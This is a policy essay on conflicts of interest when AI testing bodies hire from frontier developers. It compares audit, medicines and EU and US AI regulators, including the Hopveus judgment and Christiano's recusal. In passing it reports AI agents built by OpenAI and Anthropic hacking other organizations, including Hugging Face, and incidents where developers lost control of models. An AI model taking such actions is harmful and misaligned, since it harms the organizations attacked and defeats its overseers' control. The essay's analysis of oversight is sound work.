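In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. Erica Williams, the board's previous chair, resigned that July at the request of the chair of the SEC, which appoints the board and approves its budget, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026). The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, required a substantial cut in staff and eliminated significant funds for recruitment and relocation. A smaller staff leaves fewer people to take over when an inspector has to recuse herself, and having less money for recruitment and relocation will make it harder to hire from outside the usual firms.

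The law reserves two of the five board seats for accountants. In POGO's *Captured*, the former chair James Doty objected that this puts the profession "one vote away from domination", and argued that the board can get accounting expertise from its staff. A testing body could similarly let former developer employees run tests while people from elsewhere decide what to publish, though the people deciding would need to know enough to recognize a weak test.

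PCAOB chair Logothetis plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and in July the PCAOB named a 12-member Inspections Modernization Council. The PCAOB's ethics code does not treat members of an advisory group as biased merely because the PCAOB oversees them or their employers. If the council counts as such a group, someone from a Big Four firm could help redesign the inspections. In November the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Staff in a unit that covers one subject may handle cases involving any of the four firms, which makes recusals more likely than in a team that covers only one firm.

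### How AI testing differs

The PCAOB knows months in advance that it will inspect each of the Big Four every year, and it inspects audits that the firms have already finished. If an inspector has to withdraw, her replacement has time to learn the file. The latest reports, on the 2025 inspection cycle, came out in August 2026. By contrast, results on a new AI model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, may be due within days.

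Audit inspectors also have a settled method. They compare an auditor's work papers with written standards, and the firm can answer each criticism before the PCAOB publishes it. Two competent inspectors should usually reach similar conclusions, so one can easily replace the other, and a supervisor can check either's work for favouritism. An AI evaluator, by contrast, often has to invent new attacks for a new model. If she finds nothing, her supervisor may not be able to tell whether the model is safe, whether she lacked a good idea, or whether she stopped early to spare her old colleagues.

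The PCAOB can also draw on a large pool of former auditors, including people from smaller firms that compete with the Big Four. It pays well enough to attract them, although Sweet's salary rose from about $240,000 to $525,000 when he left for KPMG. The pay gap between regulators and industry is far wider in AI. When a testing body has to replace a screened specialist, nearly all the candidates may work for the same five developers, and the one it can afford may also need a screen.

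## EU medicines and AI bodies: ties to competitors

A recruit who is screened from her former employer's files can still help that company by blocking a competitor's product. Bank and audit supervisors have mostly not dealt with this problem. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has had to address it because a drug company went to court over experts who also worked for other drug companies.

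The EMA's scientific committee for human medicines writes an opinion on each application, and the European Commission then decides whether to approve the medicine. The committee can consult groups of outside specialists. Many of them know a disease well because they have run trials for or advised companies that make drugs for it, so the agency cannot simply exclude everyone with a tie to industry. An AI testing body that recruits from developers is in much the same position.

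### The old rule on rival products

*D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) sets out the European Medicines Agency's 2016 policy, which applied to the dispute. Under that policy, two medicines were rivals if they targeted similar patients, had the same clinical objective and could compete commercially. But the agency applied restrictions to experts only when there were one or two rival products. It reasoned that when many products treated the same condition, the amount of competition diluted any one expert's interest.

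If the EU refuses a medicine that has one competitor, that competitor may get all the patients. If it has ten and the patients spread evenly, each competitor gets a tenth of them. By the agency's count, a market of five frontier developers would have been exempt from the rule, since each has four rivals. But the dilution argument would be weak there, because most customers who give up one leading model would probably switch to the one or two most similar models rather than spread evenly over the other four.

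Even when a medicine had only one or two rivals, the restrictions covered only people in leading roles, such as a committee's chair or its rapporteur (the member who leads the assessment of a medicine). An ordinary member of an expert group could help assess a medicine that competed directly with one she was testing for its manufacturer.

### The Hopveus case

In June 2018 the French company D & A Pharma applied for permission to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The EMA's committee gave a negative opinion in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination and wanted the committee to consult the agency's standing group of psychiatric experts. The committee instead convened a temporary group, stopped that group's work before it reached an opinion, and convened another for April 2020. The committee gave a second negative opinion, and the Commission refused the application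 in July.

The company objected to two members of the temporary group, whom the judgment calls Expert A and Expert B. Expert A advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular medicines. Expert B was the principal investigator for the European Phase III trial of another treatment for alcohol dependence, Adial Pharmaceuticals' AD 04. Neither expert had a tie to Hopveus, so a screen limited to their clients' products would have let both take part.

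The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the company's case in 2022. It noted that the group had reached its conclusions collectively, that neither expert had led it and that the company could not identify any biased statement by either. It also thought the two medicines were not rivals, because AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for patients who wanted to stop. In its view, the EMA's policy allowed Expert B to take part even if the medicines were rivals.

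The Court of Justice, the higher court, rejected this reasoning in March 2024. It held that an EU body must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, however its experts actually behave. The court did not require the company to prove bias, because the group had deliberated in confidence and the company could not find out what either expert had said. The fact that the opinion was collective did not remove the problem, since any member may influence a discussion, whether or not she leads it.

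To assess whether the two medicines competed, the court considered how doctors might use them. A patient's symptoms and aims can change during treatment, and a doctor may switch between a drug for cutting down and one for giving up. The court said the General Court should have taken that into account before it ruled out competition.

The court then held that someone in Expert B's position may not join a group re-examining a rival medicine, because the company sponsoring the expert's own trial is likely to have a considerable commercial interest in that medicine being refused. Leaving before the final deliberations and vote is not enough. The same applies to an expert who currently advises a company on a rival medicine. The EMA had argued that it needed the best specialists. In an earlier case, *Pharma Mar* (2023), the court had accepted that the agency has broad discretion in balancing expertise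 against impartiality, but here it would not let the agency use inadequate restrictions to have more experts available.

The court found that the General Court had applied the wrong tests, but it did not find that AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals or that either expert had a conflict. It also declined to rule on the threshold of one or two rivals. It cancelled the Commission's refusal for a different reason: the committee should have consulted the standing psychiatric group unless it had properly found that alcohol dependence fell mainly outside psychiatry. Both experts had current ties to industry. An evaluator who has resigned from a developer and sold her shares has a weaker tie than Expert B had to the sponsor of his trial.

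### The revised policy

The European Medicines Agency (2024) rewrote its rules in December 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 May 2025. The agency now considers whether two medicines treat the same condition, instead of counting rivals. Its restrictions depend on the kind of tie, whether the tie is current, and what the person would do at the agency. Restrictions on a former employee last three years, compared with one year under the general US federal rule.

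| Tie to a drug company | As an ordinary committee member | As rapporteur |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee or shareholder | No part in any of the agency's work | No part in any of the agency's work |
| Left a job on a particular medicine within the past three years | No part in work on any of that company's medicines | Also cannot lead on any medicine for the same condition |
| Left a job on general matters within the past three years | No part in work on any of that company's medicines | Cannot lead on any of that company's medicines |
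| Currently runs a trial for the company | No part in work on that medicine or any other for the same condition | Cannot lead on any of these medicines |
| Ran a trial that ended within the past three years | No part in work on that medicine | Cannot lead on that medicine or any other for the same condition |
| Sold all shares | No restriction | No restriction |

The new policy would have kept Expert B out of the Hopveus group, but it restricts former employees much less. Someone who left a drug company last year must take no part in assessing that company's medicines, but may sit as an ordinary member when the committee assesses a medicine from the company's closest competitor. She could even lead that assessment if her old job had concerned general matters, such as the company's overall strategy, but not if she had worked on a drug for the same condition.

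Most recruits to an AI testing body are in that situation, and the agency leaves such people nearly as free to work on competitors as the bank supervisors do. A fair argument for this is that a former employee who has sold her shares earns nothing extra when her old company does well, and the policy excludes her completely if she hasn't sold them. She may still feel loyal to old colleagues or be convinced that their approach was the right one. The agency apparently regards these biases as real but less serious than a financial interest, and guards against them mainly by keeping such people out of leading roles.

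The agency also publishes its experts' declarations of interests and CVs, and the minutes of committee meetings record, where relevant, who stayed out of which discussion. A drug company can use these records to check whether a rival's former employee helped to judge its medicine. A developer whose model goes to a testing body would usually have to ask the body for this information.

These rules cover committee members and outside experts but not the agency's own employees. Under the EMA's code of conduct, which the judgment quotes, staff must also sign a declaration of interests before they take part in the agency's work, and the restrictions again depend on the tie and the person's role.

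### What the stricter rules cost

The judgment disrupted the agency's work almost at once. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that the EMA annulled its neurology experts' advice on Leqembi, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, for reasons unrelated to the drug. The agency had chosen the experts under the old rules, and they had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment. Patients and two drug companies had to wait longer as a result.

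LexisNexis, a legal publisher, expected the most trouble with rare diseases, where qualified experts are few and most inevitably work with industry. The drug companies' federation, EFPIA, gave a similar warning about strict readings of the new policy, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. Drug companies have an interest in keeping the experts they pay involved, but EFA (2025), a federation of patients' groups, also worried that patient representatives, who are few, might lose their place in important discussions because they once advised a company on what patients need.

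If only a few people have the knowledge the EMA needs and all of them have ties that would normally exclude them, the agency can partly solve the problem by inviting one as an expert witness, who gives evidence in writing or in person. A witness who appears in person attends only the part of the meeting at which the company is present, and the company can question her. She takes no part in the discussion or the conclusions.

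An AI testing body could copy this for its scarcest skills. Suppose it wants to test a developer's model with a technique that only a rival's former employee understands. She could explain the technique to the test team while the developer's staff listen and object if they think it unfair. She would then leave, without seeing the results or learning how the developer's safeguards work. This would take longer than letting her run the test, and the team would probably use the technique less well.

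### The AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, including those of the frontier developers. It also provides for a panel of outside experts to help the Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members for two years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model and ask it to demand documents from a developer, and individual members may carry out evaluations.

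Article 68 of the Act requires these experts to be independent of every provider, meaning any company that supplies AI systems or general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details. During her term, an expert may not have an employment or contractual relationship with a provider that could affect her independence. The panel does not admit her while such a tie lasts, whereas a law firm or bank supervisor admits the conflicted person and keeps her off certain files.

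Barring anyone who works for a provider from the panel prevents conflicts involving rivals without requiring the Commission to decide which providers compete with one another. A researcher running a study under contract to one developer, the AI equivalent of Expert B, could not assess another developer.

The bar also covers the provider of any AI system, so a professor who advises a small medical software company may have to choose between that work and the panel. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) is broader because it omits the condition that the contract could affect the expert's independence. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, though the Commission presumably does not apply it that way.

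Both documents cover only ties that exist when the expert applies or during her term, so someone who resigned from a frontier developer the day before she applied would satisfy the rule. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers. The earlier requirement might well have excluded many of the people who know most about frontier models.

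Applicants still have to declare to the Commission any job, consultancy or unpaid post in the field during the previous five years, as well as research funding that they or their institution received. They must also declare investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field, or a holding that carries at least 5 percent of the votes. The form does not set a penalty for any particular answer. Commission officials decide whether an interest amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint her with restrictions. They may exclude her from certain meetings or from drafting certain opinions, and may require her to abstain from a discussion or a vote.

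The AI panel has a screen as well as a bar on entry, but the Commission designs the screen separately for each person. The EMA's table lists what a former drug company employee cannot do and for how long. The AI panel has no such standard, so a former developer employee has to wait for the officials' judgment, and a competitor would struggle to argue that the officials had been too lenient. The Commission publishes members' declarations, so a competitor can at least find out about the tie.

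The regulation also limits access to confidential documents regardless of panel members' backgrounds. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, taking possible conflicts into account. If the panel obtains confidential documents from a developer, only those three of its 60 members may read them, and only for a limited time. A similar limit might have prevented the leak of the KPMG inspection list.

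Votes are harder to screen because abstaining may have the same effect as voting against. A formal warning about a model needs a majority of the panel's members. If this means all members, not only those voting, a full panel of 60 needs 31 votes. If ten members abstained because they had ties to the developer, all 31 votes would have to come from the remaining 50, which would help the developer. The panel could avoid this if its rules allowed it to leave excluded members out of the count, but the regulation as written may not permit that.

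Much of the panel's business isn't specific to one developer. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that help to improve themselves. Every leading developer has a stake in those subjects, so excluding members based on their ties to particular companies would make little sense.

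### Recruits to the AI Office

The AI Office's own employees are Commission staff, so they work under different rules, the EU Staff Regulations. Before recruiting someone, the Commission must examine whether she has a personal interest or another conflict that could impair her independence. She must declare any conflict, and the Commission can keep her off the matter concerned. The regulations do not set a screening period for former employers, so a recruit from a developer might be kept off that developer's files for months, for years or not at all.

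Cooperation with the Office was optional for developers until 2 August 2026, when enforcement began. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission can fine a company or cut it off from the EU market. Investigators may also interview a company's staff, so a recent recruit could have to question her former colleagues. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

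At least one member of the EU AI Office's safety staff, Simon Möller, joined from a frontier developer, Google, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office does not appear to have published a screening period for such recruits or a list of the cases they may not work on. It may well have made private arrangements, but a developer under investigation cannot check them.

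The leaders of the EU's AI Office raise fewer doubts about ties to competitors. Matthieu Delescluse, who heads its AI safety unit, has spent two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, came from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

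Replacing a conflicted specialist would be difficult. Transformer reported salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, a requirement that staff be EU citizens, and hiring so slow that some candidates took other jobs while waiting. The AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 people in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

One of the Office's early cases shows how a tie to a competitor could matter. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October 2026 the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after agents built by each company had hacked other organizations. If the Office screened a former Anthropic employee only from matters involving Anthropic, she could still work on the OpenAI case. A finding that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate would harm her old employer's competitor and, because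 the two incidents are alike, help set the standard by which her colleagues judged Anthropic. Her tie could make her harsher because OpenAI is a rival, or more lenient because Anthropic took similar precautions.

OpenAI could cite the Hopveus judgment in such a dispute because the right to impartial treatment comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission as much as the EMA. The company would not have to prove that the evaluator had been unfair, but it would have to show that she had a conflict of interest. A job she had left would be much weaker evidence than Expert B's current trial. If she still held Anthropic shares, the argument would be strong. The court's cancellation of the Hopveus decision also shows the risk to the Office, because a judge who finds a procedural flaw can undo years of work without deciding whether the regulator was right.

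### The envoy for industrial AI

The Commission has already faced a complaint about an AI appointee's ties, though his job is to promote the use of AI, not enforce the Act. In 2026 it made Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI, an unpaid post that lasts until March 2027. The Commission said in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that it had checked him for conflicts beforehand and that he would suspend his seats on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of the software company C3.ai.

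Transparency International EU's *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* objected that the suspended seats might still influence him. It also noted that he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens and sits on the boards of Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry, and Bloom Energy, which supplies power for data centres. Four civil society organizations have since complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, according to its *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026).

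Suspending a seat is a weaker safeguard than giving it up, because he can return to it within months. Ties as varied as these are also very hard to screen. A list of forbidden companies would have to include Google, Siemens, C3.ai and everything Temasek invests in, and advice that helped a competitor could still affect the companies on it.

### A competitor rule with five developers

The EMA's rule about competitors is workable because medicine has many separate markets. An expert whom the agency bars from work on drugs for alcohol dependence may still help to assess drugs for depression, if she knows enough about them. The five frontier developers, by contrast, sell general-purpose models to many of the same customers. Under the Court of Justice's test, products compete if users might see one as a valid alternative to another, so all five developers are plainly rivals. A full competitor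 rule would therefore leave a recruit little to do except write general guidance.

Dividing the work by subject, much as the EMA separates medicines by condition, would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator who built one developer's defences against cyber misuse could stay off cyber tests of its rivals and work on their biological risks instead. That would deal with the danger that she favours her own old methods, but it would do little about her former employer's commercial interest. Refusing a drug for one condition affects only that market, whereas a model that fails a biology test badly enough to delay its release loses sales in every market, from programming to banking, and her former employer may gain them.

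Dividing the work by role is more promising. Like a former drug company employee at the EMA, the recruit could help test rival models while someone else led the tests and wrote the conclusions. The Court of Justice thought that even junior members of a group may influence it, but it was considering people with current ties. An agency could reasonably give a larger role to someone who has left her company and sold her shares.

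Bias against a rival is also easier to catch than favouritism towards a former employer. If an evaluator reports that she broke through a competitor's safeguards, a colleague can repeat the attack. A report that she found nothing wrong with her old company's model is much harder to check. A hostile evaluator might still spend longer than other evaluators attacking rivals' models, or exaggerate the weaknesses she finds. The agency can limit this by giving every model the same testing time and having a second person rate the severity of her findings.

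A full bar on work involving competitors therefore makes most sense while the recruit still has something to gain, such as when she owns shares in her old company or has arranged to return to it. She should not test any frontier model during that time. Once those ties have ended, an agency with only a few specialists would do better to keep her off her former employer's files but let her work on its rivals, with her work checked.

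## The US AI testing center: two researchers from AI labs

The US government's testing center for frontier AI faced questions in 2026 about two researchers with ties to the companies it tests. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the center's director and replaced him within days. In September Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the center, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The nonprofit announced that he would stay out of the center's model evaluations, whichever company had built the model.

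### A small center with no permanent director

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the center as the department's hub for testing the most advanced models.

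The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Only a few of them could lead any one kind of test, so the loss of even one would be noticeable.

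The center depends on the companies' cooperation. Under President Biden, the leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. In September 2026, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

Chris Fall, whom the department chose as director instead of Burns, resigned in July after three months, as the department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST head Arvind Raman became acting director, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). In November the center still had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

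Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The arrangement also makes a screen harder to run, because a gatekeeper who controls access to files inside the center has no say over who reads or discusses them once they reach the White House.

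### Collin Burns

Burns's last job before the government chose him was at Anthropic. Accounts of his departure differ. SAN reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign, and the Associated Press wrote that the center's director was hired and fired within days.

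The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to the department, it selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process", so he may never have fully taken up the post. Mitchell's article originally stated that Burns would leave the center, but that wording has since been changed, with a note marking the change.

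The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had really started, but they don't conflict on why he was removed. "A different direction" doesn't explain the decision, and the department could have changed direction because of Anthropic. The timing makes that plausible, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Other parts of the government were less hostile. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, the Anthropic model that only about 40 organizations could access.

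Neither the official's remarks nor the department's statement about Fall mentioned Burns's shares or a recusal. The existing federal one-year rule on former employers would have kept him off specific-party matters involving Anthropic until the spring of 2027 at the latest, unless the department authorized him to take part. Under section 208, the criminal law on financial interests, he would also have had to sell any Anthropic shares, obtain a waiver or avoid work likely to affect their value directly.

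Screening a director is harder than screening an evaluator, because the director supervises everyone else, and supervising work can amount to taking part in it. A deputy would therefore have had to run all the work on Anthropic and report on it to somebody above Burns, such as the head of NIST. Anthropic had announced Mythos that same month, so the screen could have barred the center's new director from one of its most urgent cases.

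His time at OpenAI might have widened his recusal. The one-year rule would have covered OpenAI only if he had worked there within the past year, but a cautious ethics official could have added it anyway. If the center picked three of the five frontier developers at random for each comparison, a recusal from Anthropic alone would rule him out of three comparisons in five. A recusal from both former employers would rule the director out of nine in ten, at least for his first year, because only one of the ten possible groups of three leaves both out.

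That would have been a reasonable basis for choosing someone else, but the department did not cite it. It could also have considered the problem before it picked Burns, since his employment history was already known. Instead, it removed him within days, before anyone could find out whether a screen would work.

A screen might not have satisfied the administration. If officials feared that Burns would go easy on Anthropic's models, that was a concern about a conflict of interest, and an ethics office could have addressed it by keeping him away from those models. But if they objected to having a recent Anthropic employee run a federal center while the government was quarrelling with the company, the objection was political, and no screen, share sale or recusal would have resolved it.

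Fall came from government science and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Choosing him meant the center didn't need a screen against Anthropic, but it lost Burns's direct experience of two frontier developers. Other researchers at these companies may also conclude that they could give up a well-paid job to join the center and lose the new one in their first week for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

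### Paul Christiano's two positions

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later worked for the center and its predecessor on evaluating frontier models, including abilities relevant to national security. He left OpenAI well over a year before the center's predecessor existed, so the one-year rule did not apply to that job.

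Christiano's new tie, to OpenAI, is much stronger. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board. The foundation is a charity that controls the company, OpenAI Group, and holds a significant share of its equity. Christiano also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI and can halt a model's release. He attends meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer, so he hears what the directors discuss. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards, which overstates his formal power at the company.

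Axios also put his government post in the past tense, but the foundation used the present tense and called him a senior technical adviser at the center. Its announcement ends with a note that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI "as well as all model evaluations". The note makes sense only if he kept the post. His recusal also covers tests of models from Google, Anthropic and every other developer.

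Serving a company and a public body at the same time differs from leaving one for the other, because a director has a current duty to the organization, whereas a former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues. In Britain, Matt Clifford tried to combine chairing a public research agency with a job at Anthropic, but the arrangement lasted five days, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

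In April the department turned away a director who had already left Anthropic, yet in September the center apparently kept an adviser who was helping to govern OpenAI. The adviser had the closer tie to a lab, so the strength of the tie cannot explain the difference. The importance of the job may explain some of it, since an agency can more easily do without an adviser than a director on a particular case. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may explain the rest.

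### Why a tie to one company affects every test

The foundation gave no reason for the wider part of the recusal, but section 208 may explain it. The foundation owns part of OpenAI, so anything that directly and predictably changes OpenAI's value also changes the foundation's wealth. Because Christiano is a director of the foundation, the law treats that interest as his even if he owns no OpenAI shares.

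A test of an OpenAI model could clearly have such an effect. A test of a rival's model is harder to classify, because lawyers could argue either way about whether it affects OpenAI directly enough, and the answer might vary from case to case. Christiano stays out of all evaluations, so he doesn't have to make that judgment and risk a criminal penalty if he is wrong.

There are also practical reasons, which would apply even if he had no financial interest. A testing body normally wants to use the same test on several models so that it can compare them. Suppose a cyber test has 50 tasks and OpenAI's model fails 10. While reviewing a different company's results, an adviser recommends dropping five tasks as unreliable, and all five happen to be ones that OpenAI's model failed. Its failure rate falls from 20 percent to 11 percent, although the adviser never opened an OpenAI file. He may have been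 right about the five tasks, but nobody outside the testing body could be sure.

A screen could bar him from working on rankings but still let him test one rival at a time. Others could easily use those separate results to make a ranking later. If the center tests an Anthropic model in October and an OpenAI model in December, a journalist can then compare the two results.

The strongest reason is probably that Christiano could learn competitors' secrets. To test an unreleased model properly, an evaluator may need to know how its safeguards work and where they fail. If Christiano learned that one of OpenAI's rivals had found a better way to detect misuse, he might then have to attend an OpenAI committee meeting on the same problem. His duty to the government would require him to keep quiet, even though his duty to the foundation gave him a reason to speak. Even if he said nothing, he could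 hardly keep the knowledge from shaping his questions.

Rivals would also have to trust him to manage this, and they cannot hear what OpenAI's committee discusses. They share their models voluntarily, so the center could lose more from their suspicion than it would gain from his help. A bar on all evaluations is therefore a sensible precaution for a current director. It would be excessive for an evaluator who had left OpenAI a year ago and sold her shares, because she would have no duty to the company's success and nobody there to report to.

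Even with the recusal, he has spent years close to the center's evaluations and may remember weaknesses in competitors' models or the design of tests that the center still uses. The test designs are perhaps more sensitive, because OpenAI could use them much as KPMG used its leaked list of inspections. The foundation's note covers his conduct as a government adviser but not what he may tell OpenAI. The center could reduce the risk by replacing the tests he knew best, though $10 million a year may not be enough to replace many.

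### The work that remains

Evaluating frontier models is the center's main job, so his recusal rules out much of the work an adviser with his background would normally do. How much he can still do depends on how broadly the center interprets "OpenAI-related". The interpretations below combine the foundation's note with section 208.

| Assignment | Could he take part? |
|---|---|
| Testing an OpenAI model or investigating an OpenAI incident | No |
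| Testing another company's model, or ranking several | No |
| Designing a test for future models | Probably not, since the center would later use it on OpenAI's models |
| Drafting a security standard for all frontier developers | Not if it would directly and predictably affect OpenAI's value |
| Explaining published alignment research to officials | Yes |
| Advising on how to train the center's new evaluators | Probably, if he avoids current tests and models |

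A current tie would restrict work on the security standard more than an old job would. An evaluator who left OpenAI last month and kept no financial interest could help draft it. Section 208 applies to Christiano because of his seat on the board, so he could not work on an expensive requirement even if it named nobody.

OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. If Christiano advised officials to do the same, he would be supporting both his own workplace and a position that OpenAI had taken. A larger budget would probably not change OpenAI's value predictably, so section 208 might allow the advice, but a careful ethics official would still prefer that someone else give it.

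An agency must decide whether such an adviser is still worth the work of screening him. Somebody has to keep him out of meetings, restrict his access to shared folders and decide unclear cases. At the center, the person ultimately responsible is an acting director who also runs all of NIST. Christiano can explain difficult research to officials who have few other people to ask, which may be enough to justify employing him for a few days a month. If the center needed a full-time evaluator, it would have to hire someone else.

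### Reactions and later news

Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, argued that Christiano's government work and technical judgment would strengthen the company's safety oversight. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining because neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

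On this view, the public gains more from having a critic on the committee that can stop a release than it loses from his absence at the center. That is a reasonable expectation if the committee uses its power. If it mostly defers to the company's managers, the center has given up an experienced evaluator for little public benefit. The foundation presented him as independent, and his public statements since then support that, but they don't show what the committee has done with his advice.

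The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, was more sceptical of OpenAI's motives. In October 2025 OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general that within a year it would add a director who sat only on the nonprofit foundation's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The review said the appointment looked like a public relations move. It also noted that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board.

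These objections concern whether OpenAI governs itself properly, and they would apply even if Christiano gave up his government post. His dual role raises a separate worry, that OpenAI gains a friend inside the agency that tests it. His recusal addresses much of that worry if he follows it strictly. It does less about colleagues at the center who admire him, because no screen can hide his OpenAI role from them. They may be reluctant to publish a harsh finding about a company whose safety he helps oversee.

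In mid-November Christiano was still on the foundation's board. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which he called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

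Recusal from government work does not bar him from saying such things in public. But he was commenting on the security of a competitor whose models he is not allowed to evaluate for the government. A listener cannot tell whether such a remark draws on news reports, OpenAI's board papers or something he learned at the center. Part of this remark had a public source, since the interviewer mentioned researchers who had used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code.

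In his September statement, Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own recusal does not yet meet that standard, because the foundation's one-sentence note doesn't name a gatekeeper, a substitute or an official who will check compliance. If the center still published its evaluations, it could list who took part in each one, and a rival developer could at least confirm that his name was missing.

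## US Tech Force: officials on leave from AI companies

Christiano's dual role is unusual at the testing center, but another federal programme, US Tech Force, deliberately recruits people who keep their ties to technology companies. Managers from companies including OpenAI and xAI can take one or two years of unpaid leave to work for the government. They formally remain employees of their company, continue to receive shares it had already promised them, and can return afterwards. In March 2026 the Justice Department advised that they may generally keep the shares, but it assumed that they would stay out of every matter affecting their company.

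### Who has joined

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched Tech Force in December 2025 and sought about 1,000 technologists for the first group, mostly early-career engineers who would serve for two years. They would work with senior managers whom OPM described as "sourced directly from industry". According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, the government is recruiting more than 100 such managers from partner companies, which can nominate their own employees.

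Dille listed 28 partners for the trade publication MeriTalk, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google's public-sector business. Another nine joined in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. The two lists include four of the five frontier developers, all but Anthropic.

Hiring has been slower than OPM planned. In May 2026, FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reported that at least 15 managers were waiting for OPM to match them with an agency. The first manager started at OPM in June, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. OPM did not say which company that person came from. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 500 Tech Force engineers had started work across the government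 by mid-November, half the original goal. That figure does not separate managers on leave from the young engineers, so outsiders cannot tell how many officials still have a job at an AI company.

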